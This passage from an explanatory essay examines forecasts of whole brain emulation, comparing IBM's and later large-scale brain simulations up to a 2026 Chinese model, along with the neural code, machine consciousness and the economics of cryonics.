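Hanson estimated the size of the jump from history. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and the industrial economy doubled every 15 years. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry. Hanson wrote that another jump of similar size would make the economy double in between a week and a month, though dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

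Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson admitted that economists did not know precisely why the Industrial Revolution happened. His account of labour costs is more persuasive, although mines, power stations and chip factories would have to multiply as fast as the workers. He was also less confident than the magazine made him sound. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he said that the article's opening was a bit too bold, because he had written that a great discontinuity "may follow" and the printed version said that he expected one.

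Hanson's forecast does not require a machine more intelligent than a person. A large supply of cheap, ordinary minds could transform the economy even if Good's chain of improvements stopped immediately. The number of these minds would grow faster than total wealth, so their wages would fall to the cost of running them, while people who owned land or businesses grew rich. Investors would copy only the most productive workers, and if those workers were docile, there might be trillions of copies of a few docile people.

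How suddenly human brain emulation arrived would depend on which technology was ready last. If it was computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulated mice and monkeys to appear before emulated people, giving society some warning. If it was neuron models, computers would already be powerful enough to emulate a human brain, and researchers might go from simple animals to people very quickly.

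### What IBM simulated

News reports made such copies sound closer than they were. In her column on the San Jose Summit, Arrison wrote that Modha "has already simulated a rat brain". The Financial Times had said much the same of his earlier work on mice, in an article that Modha (2008) quoted on his blog. Yet a year before the Summit, Modha (2007) had written in *FAQs and Summary* that his group's model was not a rat brain.

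The model had 55 million neurons and 442 billion synapses, numbers chosen to match a rat's cortex, the outer layer of its brain. It ran on a Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 32,768 processors. Each neuron was a single point, without the branching fibres of a real cell. The simplest equation for a cell of this kind follows one voltage, V:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here I is the current arriving from other cells, V₀ is the resting voltage, R is the cell's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the effect of past input fades. When V passes a threshold, the cell fires a pulse and V drops back. Sandberg and Bostrom report that a smaller run of IBM's program used a slightly richer equation, which takes 13 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which represent the currents through a cell's membrane, take 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond.

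IBM's program saved further work by updating a synapse only when one of the two cells it joined had fired, though it updated every neuron each millisecond. If cells fire once a second on average, each synapse needs two updates a second instead of a thousand. The program slowed down in proportion to the average firing rate. Simulating one second of activity took nine seconds when cells fired once a second and 45 when they fired five times a second. Modha called this speed "near real-time".

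The program connected the neurons according to what Modha called "a certain random graph", not the wiring of a real rat's brain. Four-fifths of the neurons excited the cells they were connected to and one-fifth inhibited them, roughly as in a real cortex, but the network could not contain anything a particular rat had learned. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, it was a simulation and not an emulation. It showed that a computer could handle a rat-sized number of simple parts.

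Modha wanted to run the model with many different settings to uncover the general principles by which the cortex works, rather than copy an animal. *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* (2008), the November announcement of a project with five universities, describes the goal as a machine with the brain's abilities for perception and action, and roughly its small size and low power consumption. Modha needed to understand the brain to do this, whereas emulation was attractive because it would not require that understanding.

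Modha also estimated what a human-sized version would need. The human cortex has about 22 billion neurons, or 400 times as many as the model. The Blue Gene/L had a speed of 92 teraflop/s and 8 terabytes of memory, so

400 × 92 teraflop/s = 36.8 petaflop/s
400 × 8 terabytes = 3.2 petabytes

He called this a "naïve extrapolation", and it still assumes a simulation that runs slower than real time. Running in real time at one pulse per second would require a machine nine times faster, at about 330 petaflop/s.

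At the Summit, Modha estimated that an IBM supercomputer might simulate a human brain in real time by 2018. This was a reasonable forecast about hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom put the fastest computer of May 2008 at 1.7 petaflop/s and found that supercomputers became ten times faster every 3.9 years, which would give about 600 petaflop/s ten years later. But Modha's estimate was for point neurons with random wiring. The electrical model in the roadmap would need a computer 30,000 times as fast.

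Modha gave three reasons why the time was right. Neuroscience had matured enough to trace neurons through the brain, supercomputers were ready, and nanotechnology was advancing quickly. His own results supported the claim about supercomputers. Tracing neurons would help only once researchers had traced enough of them to replace the random graph, and nanotechnology presumably mattered for building compact brain-like hardware later. He also reminded the audience that no existing computer could even remotely mimic the human mind.

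### The neural code

Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, thought that all of this missed the main difficulty. He quoted the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel, who said that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a mind. Researchers could record the pulses that nerve cells fire, but they did not know the neural code, the rules by which those pulses represent a perception or a memory.

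Horgan's updated version of the article for Scientific American, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, describes the candidate codes. In the 1930s the British neurobiologist Edgar Adrian found that sensory cells from frogs and eels fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger. If only the rate matters, the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing, because each contains three pulses. If the timing matters too, they can mean different things, and a cell can carry much more information. The message might also depend on many cells firing together, or on a few very selective ones. Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried had found single neurons that responded to pictures of a particular person, such as Bill Clinton. Koch doubted that one code was universal, because hearing has to track much faster changes than smell does.

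A week before the Summit, Modha (2008) called the question "extremely important" for his field. He described an experiment in which researchers directly stimulated the auditory cortex of rats. The rats could base decisions on timing differences as short as three milliseconds.

The unsolved neural code is a serious problem for loading knowledge into a brain through a chip, which was part of the future Horgan attacked. It is less of a problem for emulation, because a program that reproduced every pulse at the right moment would preserve the code without anyone having to understand it, just as a person can copy a recording of a speech without knowing the language. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a correct model of individual cells will also produce the synchronised rhythms that some researchers connect with consciousness, if those rhythms arise from the cells' behaviour.

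But engineers copying a brain would still need to know how accurate the recording must be. Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously assumed that an emulation must capture timing to within about a millisecond. If the emulation produced nonsense, engineers who did not understand how the brain works would struggle to find the mistake.

Koch was more hopeful than Horgan about reading the brain's code. When Horgan asked him in *Christof Koch on Free Will* whether scientists would ever crack it, Koch said, "Of course," noting that researchers could already make a good guess at which video someone was watching from the blood flow in the visual part of the brain. This is still far from reading a memory cell by cell.

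Steven Rose, the neurobiologist whom Horgan quoted on the brain's computing power, had a different objection. He imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything happening in his brain as he watches a red bus. He argued that it could not reveal what he feels, because his response depends on his whole history, including the time a bus nearly ran him over as a child. Scientists would need that history to interpret the recording, but an emulation would only have to reproduce the response. If the childhood incident still affects Rose, it must have left some physical trace, which a sufficiently detailed copy would include but a network with random wiring would not.

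A blogger at Econlib (2008) told Hanson that no emulator could direct his body to catch a baseball, because it had not lived in that body while he was learning. A copy of the trained brain would contain most of what the training had changed, but not necessarily all. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the spinal cord also learns, and that an emulated brain connected to a generic spinal cord might need months of something like rehabilitation. They thought the spinal cord would be easy to scan as well, since it has only about one neuron for every ten thousand in the brain.

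### Would the copy be conscious?

Koch and Tononi agreed that a machine could in theory be conscious, but doubted that copying a brain was the way to make one. On their theory, how conscious something is depends on its integrated information, which is the information it generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. They write this quantity as Φ (phi) and measure it in bits. A light sensor with two possible states, on and off, generates one bit. A camera chip with a million such sensors has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but each sensor works independently, so the chip integrates no information. A person who looks at a dark screen rules out an enormous number of other experiences, and does so as a single system whose parts affect one another.

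They proposed a test in which a machine looks at a picture and briefly says what is happening. Shown a man pointing a gun at another man in front of shelves of bottles, it should recognise a robbery in a liquor store. No program in 2008 came close to passing. Programs have since become good at describing pictures, but Koch has moved further from the idea that software can be conscious. His 2019 book is subtitled *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*. In later versions of the theory, Φ depends on the physical connections in the hardware. Under these versions, a chip built like a brain could be conscious, but a perfect emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would not be.

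That conclusion depends on the strength of integrated information theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory starts from features of experience assumed to be certain and infers what kind of physical system could have them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of its critics, pointed out that a simple grid of logic gates could score higher than a brain on the theory's measure of consciousness.

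Even if Koch is right, the argument for machine intelligence still holds, because an emulation with no inner life could design computers or do the office work Hanson described. Both tasks depend only on behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom left consciousness and personal identity out of their feasibility study because they considered both poorly understood and hard to test for. Both questions matter much more to anyone who hopes to wake up in the computer, including people who saw emulation as a way to revive the frozen dead.

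### Which details matter?

The argument depends on step 2, the claim that some details make no difference. Sandberg and Bostrom called this scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following every atom. But they cannot ignore the small eddies in turbulent water, because these keep changing the large ones. If brains are like turbulence, an emulation would have to include the smallest scale, and Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that this would make it infeasible.

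They listed what a model of pulses and connections might leave out. They thought an emulation would very likely need to include short-term changes in the strength of synapses, as well as undiscovered signalling chemicals and membrane channels, but expected these to be easy to add. They thought chemicals that spread through the spaces between cells were somewhat likely to matter and would be harder to model. Glia, the brain's supporting cells, might also process information, which would increase the memory needed at least tenfold but the computation by much less, because glia act slowly. Quantum computing in the brain would make the plan unworkable, but both they and Koch considered it very unlikely. By one estimate, the necessary quantum states would collapse about ten billion times faster than nerve cells operate.

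Such a list can cover only the complications people have thought of. Koch and Tononi gave more worrying evidence from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has just 302 nerve cells. Biologists published its complete wiring diagram, with about 6,000 chemical synapses, in 1986. More than twenty years later, nobody had a working model of how this nervous system functions.

Sandberg and Bostrom knew about the problem with the worm and attributed it to missing measurements. Its neurons are so small that researchers had not recorded their electrical behaviour in detail, so they knew how the neurons were connected but not the rules governing their activity. On that explanation, brain simulation could still work in principle, but the timetable becomes less plausible because a human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons to measure.

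The roadmap also proposes testing this by training a snail or an insect to respond to a signal, scanning its brain, and running the emulation in a simulated body. If the emulation responded to the signal as the trained animal had, the scan must have captured the details that store the memory, even if nobody could identify them.

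## Was a human brain simulated by 2018, or since?

No one had simulated a human brain by 2018. By 2026 a Chinese supercomputer had run a network with as many model neurons and synapses as a human brain, but most of its connections were random. Nobody had yet made a working copy of any brain, even a worm's.

Modha's forecast could mean several things. In March 2009, five months after the San Jose Summit, he repeated his prediction that computers would be able to simulate the workings of the human brain by 2018, as Scientific American's *Computers have a lot to learn from the human brain, engineers say* reported. He added that a computer comparable to the brain would need about 38 petaflop/s and 3,584 terabytes of memory, close to his earlier extrapolation from the rat-sized model, which ran slower than real time. By November he had a larger model and a much higher estimate.

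### IBM's cat-scale model

Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, described a network of 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, more than a cat has in its cortex. It ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Each neuron was still modeled as a single point, but other parts of the model had become more realistic. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1, the synapses could strengthen and weaken, and the connections largely followed a statistical map of the circuits in a cat's cortex.

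IBM put the speed at 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, although one run took only 83 seconds for each second of brain activity. That run covered about 4.5 per cent as much cortex as a person has, on a machine rated at half a petaflop/s. Scaling it up to a whole human cortex in real time gives

0.5 petaflop/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 920 petaflop/s

or nearly an exaflop/s, which is 1,000 petaflop/s. Modha said that "over" one exaflop/s and 4 petabytes of memory would be necessary, and gave 2019 as the date. His requirement had grown about 26-fold in eight months while the date had moved by one year. On the supercomputer trend of the time, 38 petaflop/s was due around 2013, so his original date had left a wide margin. The new estimate used it up.

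When the researchers stimulated the model, activity spread through it in patterns that resembled recordings from real brains. It also alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does in sleep. Modha wrote, however, that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese". In one demonstration, the researchers fed in the IBM logo and watched the activity travel through the layers of simulated cortex, but Modha warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo.

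The work won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, led the Blue Brain project, which was also trying to build a brain from the bottom up, on an older IBM machine. Five days after the announcement, he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, calling it a hoax. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) quotes the letter at length. Markram thought the model was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", and that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points. His scientific objection was that point neurons leave out a cell's branches and the details of its membrane channels (The Kurzweil Library, *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist*, 2009).

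Modha had already conceded much of this, saying before the announcement that the model was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain, insisting that it was a "cat-SCALE simulation". But the title he and his colleagues gave their paper, "The Cat is Out of the Bag", did little to prevent this mistake.

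Markram was right about the biology, but his criticism of the computing was unfair. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a competing project, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted any other neural simulator could handle so many processors. IBM's program had divided the work among its processors with a deviation of only 0.3 per cent. This was an achievement in computer science rather than biology, and the prize was for computing.

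Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* judged that the activity in both groups' simulations, even the more biologically detailed one, looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like anything a waking cat does. Markram had also promised more than Modha. He said in a 2009 lecture that he would simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. The detailed model his group published in 2015 had about 31,000 neurons.

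### Human numbers

In 2012, IBM ran a simulation with as many synapses as the human brain. In *10¹⁴*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) reported simulating 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q machine with almost 1.6 million processor cores. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so the half second of activity they simulated took about 13 minutes.

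The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but each had only about 260 synapses, whereas a human neuron has more than a thousand. The proportions were wrong because IBM had moved from modelling a brain to testing the design of a brain-inspired chip. The network consisted of two billion copies of the chip's basic unit, connected according to a map of the macaque brain. Wong and colleagues said they had "not built a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain".

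The next large run came closer to human scale. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai published the Digital Brain, a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The group took the broad pattern of connections from brain scans and modelled each neuron as a point. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), the program did not store information about individual synapses.

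In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a smaller brain with more realistic cells. Its model covered the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. GeekWire (2025) reports that the researchers built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and connections. Such databases combine measurements from many animals, so the model represents a typical mouse cortex rather than that of any one mouse. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes using the model for medical research into how seizures spread and how brain waves affect attention.

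That same year, Golosio and colleagues projected that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of a human cortex, would fit on JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany. Their largest actual run used 1,024 graphics processors on an Italian machine, enough for about 230 million neurons. To estimate the requirements of bigger networks, they had four processors each build their share of a huge network without building the rest. This measures memory use and construction time, but no signals pass through the network. They also ran a more lifelike model of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, which had 4 million neurons and ran about 15 times slower than real time.

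### CerebroSim

The largest brain simulation by the end of 2026 was a Chinese one. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which they ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. (A node is one of the many linked computers that make up such a machine.)

They began with magnetic resonance scans and divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks called voxels. Each voxel received neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter, with 16 billion in the cortex and 70 billion in the rest of the brain. They estimated how strongly each voxel connects to every other from a second kind of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres. The program then drew individual synapses at random to match those estimates, and drew each synapse's strength and the time a signal takes to cross it from bell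 curves. The simulated neurons are points like those IBM used in 2007.

The synapses never change, so the network cannot learn. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought too little was known about how synapses change across the whole brain to set the numbers reliably. IBM's 2009 model had included learning.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Speed | Biological detail |
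|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | Dawn, 147,456 processors | 83 to 1,000 times slower than real time | Point neurons, synapses that learn, statistical wiring |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia, 1.6 million cores | 1,542 times slower | Chip units in place of cells |
| Fudan Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | Slower than real time | Point neurons, wiring estimated from scans |
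| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Slower than real time | Detailed neurons, wiring of a typical mouse |
| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 graphics processors | 15 times slower | Point neurons, a small patch of each area |
| JUPITER projection, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | Never run | Point neurons, random wiring |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated | Point neurons, random wiring guided by scans, no learning |

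Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, or 48 minutes. They do not state how much brain activity it simulated, so nobody can work out how far the simulation was from real time. Their figure of 91 per cent efficiency measures how well the simulation scaled, not how close it came to real time. When they enlarged the model and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the run took only slightly longer.

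The speed of the arithmetic shows where the difficulty lies. Each node can perform up to 120.6 trillion operations a second, so

18,432 × 120.6 teraflop/s ≈ 2,220 petaflop/s

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, or 1.1 per cent of that peak. The same machine does far better on Linpack, the standard test for ranking supercomputers, which involves solving a large set of linear equations. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) reports a Linpack result of 2,198 petaflop/s, about 80 per cent of the full machine's theoretical peak.

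Linpack suits such machines because a processor can fetch a block of numbers and use each of them many times. In a brain simulation, by contrast, whenever a model neuron fires, the program has to find its synapses, look up the target cells scattered across memory, and make one small change to each. The processors spend most of their time waiting for data. The signals must also travel between nodes, in messages that average only 357 bytes. LineShine's network needs packets of several thousand bytes to work at full speed, so 357-byte messages sent one at a time would use about 4 per cent of its capacity.

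Much of the design work on CerebroSim went into reducing this waste. The program bundles messages that are going the same way. Because nerve signals take an average of 76 simulation steps to arrive, it can also send many of them early, while the processors are busy with other work. Fugaku had the same problem when it simulated the mouse cortex, running at an estimated 7.3 petaflop/s although it is capable of more than 400.

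Brain simulations like Modha's run out of memory and communication capacity long before they run out of arithmetic capacity. His extrapolation nevertheless assumed that a machine with more operations per second could simulate a proportionally larger brain. The forecasters who measured the brain in calculations per second assumed something similar.

### Why size is not likeness

A table with one entry for each pair of voxels has about 400 million entries. CerebroSim has 100 trillion synapses, or about 250,000 for each entry. An average voxel in the cortex contains some 870,000 neurons, and the scans estimate how strongly the neurons in one voxel connect to those in another, but not which cell connects to which. The details that the scans don't provide are filled in at random.

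The program uses this randomness to save memory. It can store the starting number of a random sequence instead of every synapse, then generate the same synapses again whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 per cent of the original. This method works only because the synapses are random and never change. The connections that store a person's memories can't be regenerated this way, so an emulation would have to store each one.

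Feng and colleagues offer little evidence that the network behaves like a brain. They show the firing of 5,638 neurons from four voxels, under settings meant to represent a healthy brain and an epileptic one, and the healthy version fires more steadily. This is a reasonable first check, but it covers less than a ten-millionth of the neurons. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record.

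*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough assessment of what is missing. It follows Sandberg and Bostrom in requiring an emulation to produce the right behaviour for the same internal reasons as the original. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or find that there was none.

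Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale from pure simulation to emulation. A model at the emulation end has a complete and verified wiring diagram, neurons divided into compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical systems that adjust how whole circuits respond. CerebroSim does well on the share of the brain's neurons that it includes, but it is much nearer the simulation end because its wiring is statistical, its neurons are points, and its connections are fixed. The assessment is somewhat more credible because its writers want the field to grow and could have gained from a more flattering one. They include Philip Shiu, who built the best-known fly model, and Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse cortex.

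### Missing measurements

A good model of a brain needs recordings of its activity, a map of its connections, and information about the molecules that determine how each connection behaves. Researchers have made great progress on the first two since 2008, but not enough for an emulation.

Recording has improved about a hundredfold, counting both the number of neurons and how often each is measured. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded every pulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The best coverage was about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the roundworm. Methods that cover so many cells are usually too slow to catch single pulses. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, around 1 per cent of the brain. Physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording a whole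 mammalian brain in this way.

Mapping has no such limit, because technicians can take as long as they like over dead tissue. By 2025 there were about ten complete connectomes of the worm and several of the adult fruit fly. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covered a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample was of similar volume, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of a whole human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least two zettabytes (two million petabytes).

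The price of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome of 1986 to around $100 in recent zebrafish projects, chiefly because software now does most of the tracing. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. Mapping them for a billion dollars would require a price of about a cent per neuron. The price fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every five years, and at that rate the remaining 13 halvings would take about 70 years. AI tracing tools are improving quickly, so it may happen much sooner, but human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish.

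A complete map would still leave out much of the information needed for a model. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals very little about which chemical it releases, which receptors receive it, or which channels the cell's membrane contains. Those details determine how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires. The 2008 roadmap called this the least understood step, and it remains unsolved. One promising technique makes the tissue swell until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and it preserves labels that identify particular proteins. Recordings and a wiring diagram from the same animal would also help, but such pairs are extremely rare.

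### What the worm and fly models can do

Modellers have begun to simulate the worm, whose 302 nerve cells still had no working model in 2008. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of the field, describes BAAIWorm, which connects a simulated body in a simulated environment to a detailed model of the circuit linking the worm's senses to its movements. The body's movements change what the worm senses next, as they would in life. Zanichelli and colleagues say models of this kind reproduce basic behaviours.

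Simulations of the fruit fly brain have reached a larger scale. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum noted that no one could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Shiu's group has since turned a connectome of the adult fly, with more than 100,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, into a model of the whole brain. Its neurons are as simple as CerebroSim's, but the model correctly predicted how particular neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming.

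This is the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram is useful. The fly model has about a millionth as many neurons as CerebroSim, but its connections come from a real brain, and it made predictions that experiments could confirm. It supports the hope expressed in the roadmap that some details can be left out. It does not show which details matter for memory, since neither the fly model nor the worm model has reproduced anything that a particular animal had learned, a test proposed in the roadmap.

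Larger models are also harder to correct. According to the review, it is difficult to infer the right settings for a large network of spiking neurons from recordings, or to fit the network to one person. Each attempt requires rerunning the whole simulation.

### How the 2018 forecast turned out

If Modha meant only that a sufficiently fast machine would exist, he was right by his first estimate. Summit, a supercomputer that IBM built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 122 petaflop/s in June 2018, three times the speed he had estimated. He was a few years early by his second estimate, because no machine reached an exaflop/s on the standard test until 2022.

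The network itself took longer. IBM's 2012 run had enough synapses, but it simulated a chip design. R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (2018) reported in March that existing simulation methods could represent about 1 per cent of a human brain's neurons on a petascale supercomputer. Machines ten to a hundred times faster would have brought little progress without a new algorithm that used memory better. The Fudan model reached the right number of neurons six years after Modha's date, but had fewer synapses than the usual estimate for a human brain. CerebroSim matched both numbers two years later.

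Modha had also predicted at the Summit that the simulation would run in real time, and this was wrong. Nobody has shown a network the size of a human brain running as fast as a living one. The macaque model had about a twenty-thousandth as many neurons and still ran 15 times slower than real time, although it used only 32 processors. Better memory and faster links between chips could close this gap without any advance in neuroscience.

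A working copy of a human brain is much further off, mainly because researchers still need the wiring of a whole human brain, the molecular details of its synapses, and a reliable way to infer from these how each cell behaves. Computing power is a lesser obstacle. In 2026 researchers did not yet have all of this information even for the worm. Modha never promised a copy of a particular person's brain, but readers who heard that he would "simulate the human brain" could easily have expected one. The argument from brain simulation to machine intelligence needed something close to such a copy, but machines learned to do skilled intellectual work without it.

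## Why did cryonics enter the argument, and can it work?

A working copy of a human brain may be many decades away, and some people who hope to be copied expect to die first. Cryonics aims to preserve them until copying is possible. At the San Jose Summit, the economist James Miller of Smith College argued that belief in the singularity should make cryonics far more attractive.

### Miller's advice to believers

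Miller asked how people would behave differently if they expected a world close to paradise within 20 to 30 years. According to Wood, they would avoid danger and long-term investments, and skip long training that technology might soon make pointless, such as learning a foreign language. The Kurzweil Library's *Expectation of Machine Intelligence Could Change Social Behavior, Says Economist* (2008) adds that lower saving would raise interest rates and believers would pay more for safe cars.

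Arrison quotes Miller as finding it hard to understand why a rational believer would come to the conference, since an accident on the way would mean missing utopia. If the drive carries a 1 in 200,000 chance of death, someone with forty years left to live loses, on average, about an hour and three-quarters of life by making it. Someone who expects another thousand years loses about 44 hours, a large loss for a day of talks. Arrison also noticed that a believer who follows the advice to save less may lack the money needed to live long enough to reach the singularity.

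Miller expected interest in cryonics to boom for a related reason. Believers would need storage for only a short time, and would not have to trust their descendants to look after them for hundreds of years. If storage has a chance r of failing in any year, the chance that it lasts n years is

S = (1 − r)ⁿ

The advantage of a short wait depends on the assumed annual risk, r. If r is 1 per cent, a body has a 74 per cent chance of lasting 30 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200. If r is 0.1 per cent, those chances rise to 97 and 82 per cent, so the date of the singularity matters much less.

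Miller's argument doesn't account for people who will live to see the singularity without cryonics. Suppose a thirty-year-old has a one-in-ten chance of dying before sixty. If the singularity is 30 years away, cryonics can help in at most 10 per cent of cases. If it is 200 years away, the same person will almost certainly need storage, perhaps for 150 years. With a 1 per cent chance of failure each year, the storage has a 22 per cent chance of lasting that long. An early singularity can therefore make cryonics less valuable for the young. Miller's reasoning is much stronger for people of seventy or eighty. He followed his own advice in one respect, since MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies* describes him as a member of Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona.

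### Two bloggers recommend it

In December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky each urged their readers to sign up for cryonics. In *We Agree*, Hanson (2008) noted that most people die with an intact brain because some other part of the body fails first. He admitted that freezing does a great deal of damage, perhaps more than whatever was about to kill the patient. But a body in liquid nitrogen barely changes for millennia. If someone eventually achieves whole brain emulation and freezing has not destroyed the information it needs, the patient can live again as an emulation.

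Hanson thought these two conditions more likely than not, and concluded that most people who died in 2008 need not have died. That follows only if both conditions are likely to hold together. If they are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 71 per cent for there to be an even chance that both hold.

He thought cryonics was worth its price even at a 5 per cent chance of success, for someone with a typical American income who would enjoy living in the future. This claim can be checked using the prices that Yudkowsky (2008) gave in *You Only Live Twice*. Yudkowsky paid $120 a year for membership of the Cryonics Institute in Michigan and $180 a year for life insurance to cover the procedure. Forty years of these payments would total $12,000, or $240,000 per expected revival at a 5 per cent chance. American regulators of the time valued preventing a death at several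 million dollars. The comparison ignores interest and assumes that a revival is worth as much as a life saved, which depends on the kind of world in which the person is revived.

Yudkowsky himself compared the information in a person to data on a hard drive. Overwriting a drive with zeroes may leave traces that a specialist with the right microscope can read, he wrote, so anyone who wants to be certain the data is gone should set fire to the drive. Pumping a person full of antifreeze and cooling them slowly is likewise "not a secure way to erase a person". A reader who knew about hard drives replied that the recovery would fail because the microscope cannot show which traces came first. Another asked for positive evidence that the necessary information survives death and freezing, and complained that without it the argument amounted to "you can't prove it won't work". The complaint was fair,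 because the analogy makes it plausible that some information survives but gives no reason to think that enough does.

### Five conditions

For cryonics to succeed, several things must all go right. The table multiplies their probabilities. The figures are invented, except in the second row, which uses the 1 per cent yearly risk from above.

| Condition | 30-year wait | 200-year wait |
|---|---|---|
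| Preservation keeps the information that matters | 40% | 40% |
| The organisation keeps the body cold | 74% | 13% |
| Somebody develops a way to revive it | 50% | 50% |
| Somebody chooses to revive this patient | 80% | 80% |
| The person revived is the one who died | 70% | 70% |
| **All five** | **8.3%** | **1.5%** |

Hanson's 5 per cent threshold lies between the two results. However, the table makes the 30-year wait look better than it should, because researchers are less likely to find a way to revive people in 30 years than in 200.

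Multiplying in this way is correct only if each figure is the chance of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. People tend to estimate each one separately, as though the conditions were independent, and they are not. Suppose the future will be either prosperous or wretched, with equal chances. In a prosperous one, the organisation survives, the technology arrives and somebody uses it, each with a probability of 0.9. In a wretched one, each has a probability of 0.1. Taken alone, every condition has a probability of one half, and multiplying three halves gives 12.5 per cent. The true figure is

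½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365

or nearly three times as much. Long lists of conditions can therefore make cryonics look worse than it is.

One of Hanson's readers argued that medical progress could also threaten cryonics. Medicine that can revive a frozen patient must include medicine that keeps healthy people alive, which is easier and will probably come first. People would then stop signing up while existing patients were still waiting to be revived, and an organisation that relied on new members' fees would run short of money.

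Alcor tries to avoid this by putting part of each patient's payment into a trust. *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* puts the trust at $17.3 million in 2022, or about $70,000 for each of 248 patients. A return of 2 per cent above inflation would provide $1,400 a year per patient. The patients are stored in Arizona in steel cylinders that have no power supply and are topped up with liquid nitrogen once a week, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* (2026). Alcor says the project could last centuries, a much longer wait than Miller had in mind. Hanson thought patients could also invest money to pay for their own revival.

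In *Will Cryonics Work?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle replaces the chain with a race between a means of revival and information-theoretic death, which is damage so complete that no technology, however advanced, could work out what the brain was like before. The patient lives if the means of revival arrives first and is dead otherwise. Since almost nothing changes in liquid nitrogen, most of the risk of information-theoretic death comes in the hours around death and during cooling.

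### Ice and glass

Best (2008), in *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice*, calculated how much cold slows the chemistry of decay. Best worked for the Cryonics Institute, so he had an interest in the answer, but the calculation is standard. If a reaction runs at rate k₁ at temperature T₁ and at rate k₂ at a lower temperature T₂, both measured from absolute zero, then

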